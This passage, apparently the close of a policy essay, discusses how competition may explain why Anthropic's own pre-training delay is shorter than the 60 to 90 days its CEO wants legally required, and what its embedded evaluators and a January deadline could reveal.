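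Competition still seems to have limited what Anthropic was willing to do. Amodei wants the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own wait is 14 days. Anthropic calls it an experiment and may lengthen it, so caution about an untested rule could explain part of the difference. But a company that waits alone has to do its research with an older model while its rivals use their newest. The self-undermining argument predicts this pattern, in which a developer adopts weaker safety measures than it thinks everyone should because its rivals won't match stronger ones.

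It is too early to say whether the six weeks will make the next model safer or whether other companies will follow. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help answer the first question by reporting which security and alignment problems the company found before training began, and which it fixed.

January will be a better test. Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress, and it would give up much more by keeping that promise if OpenAI or Google had just released a stronger model.
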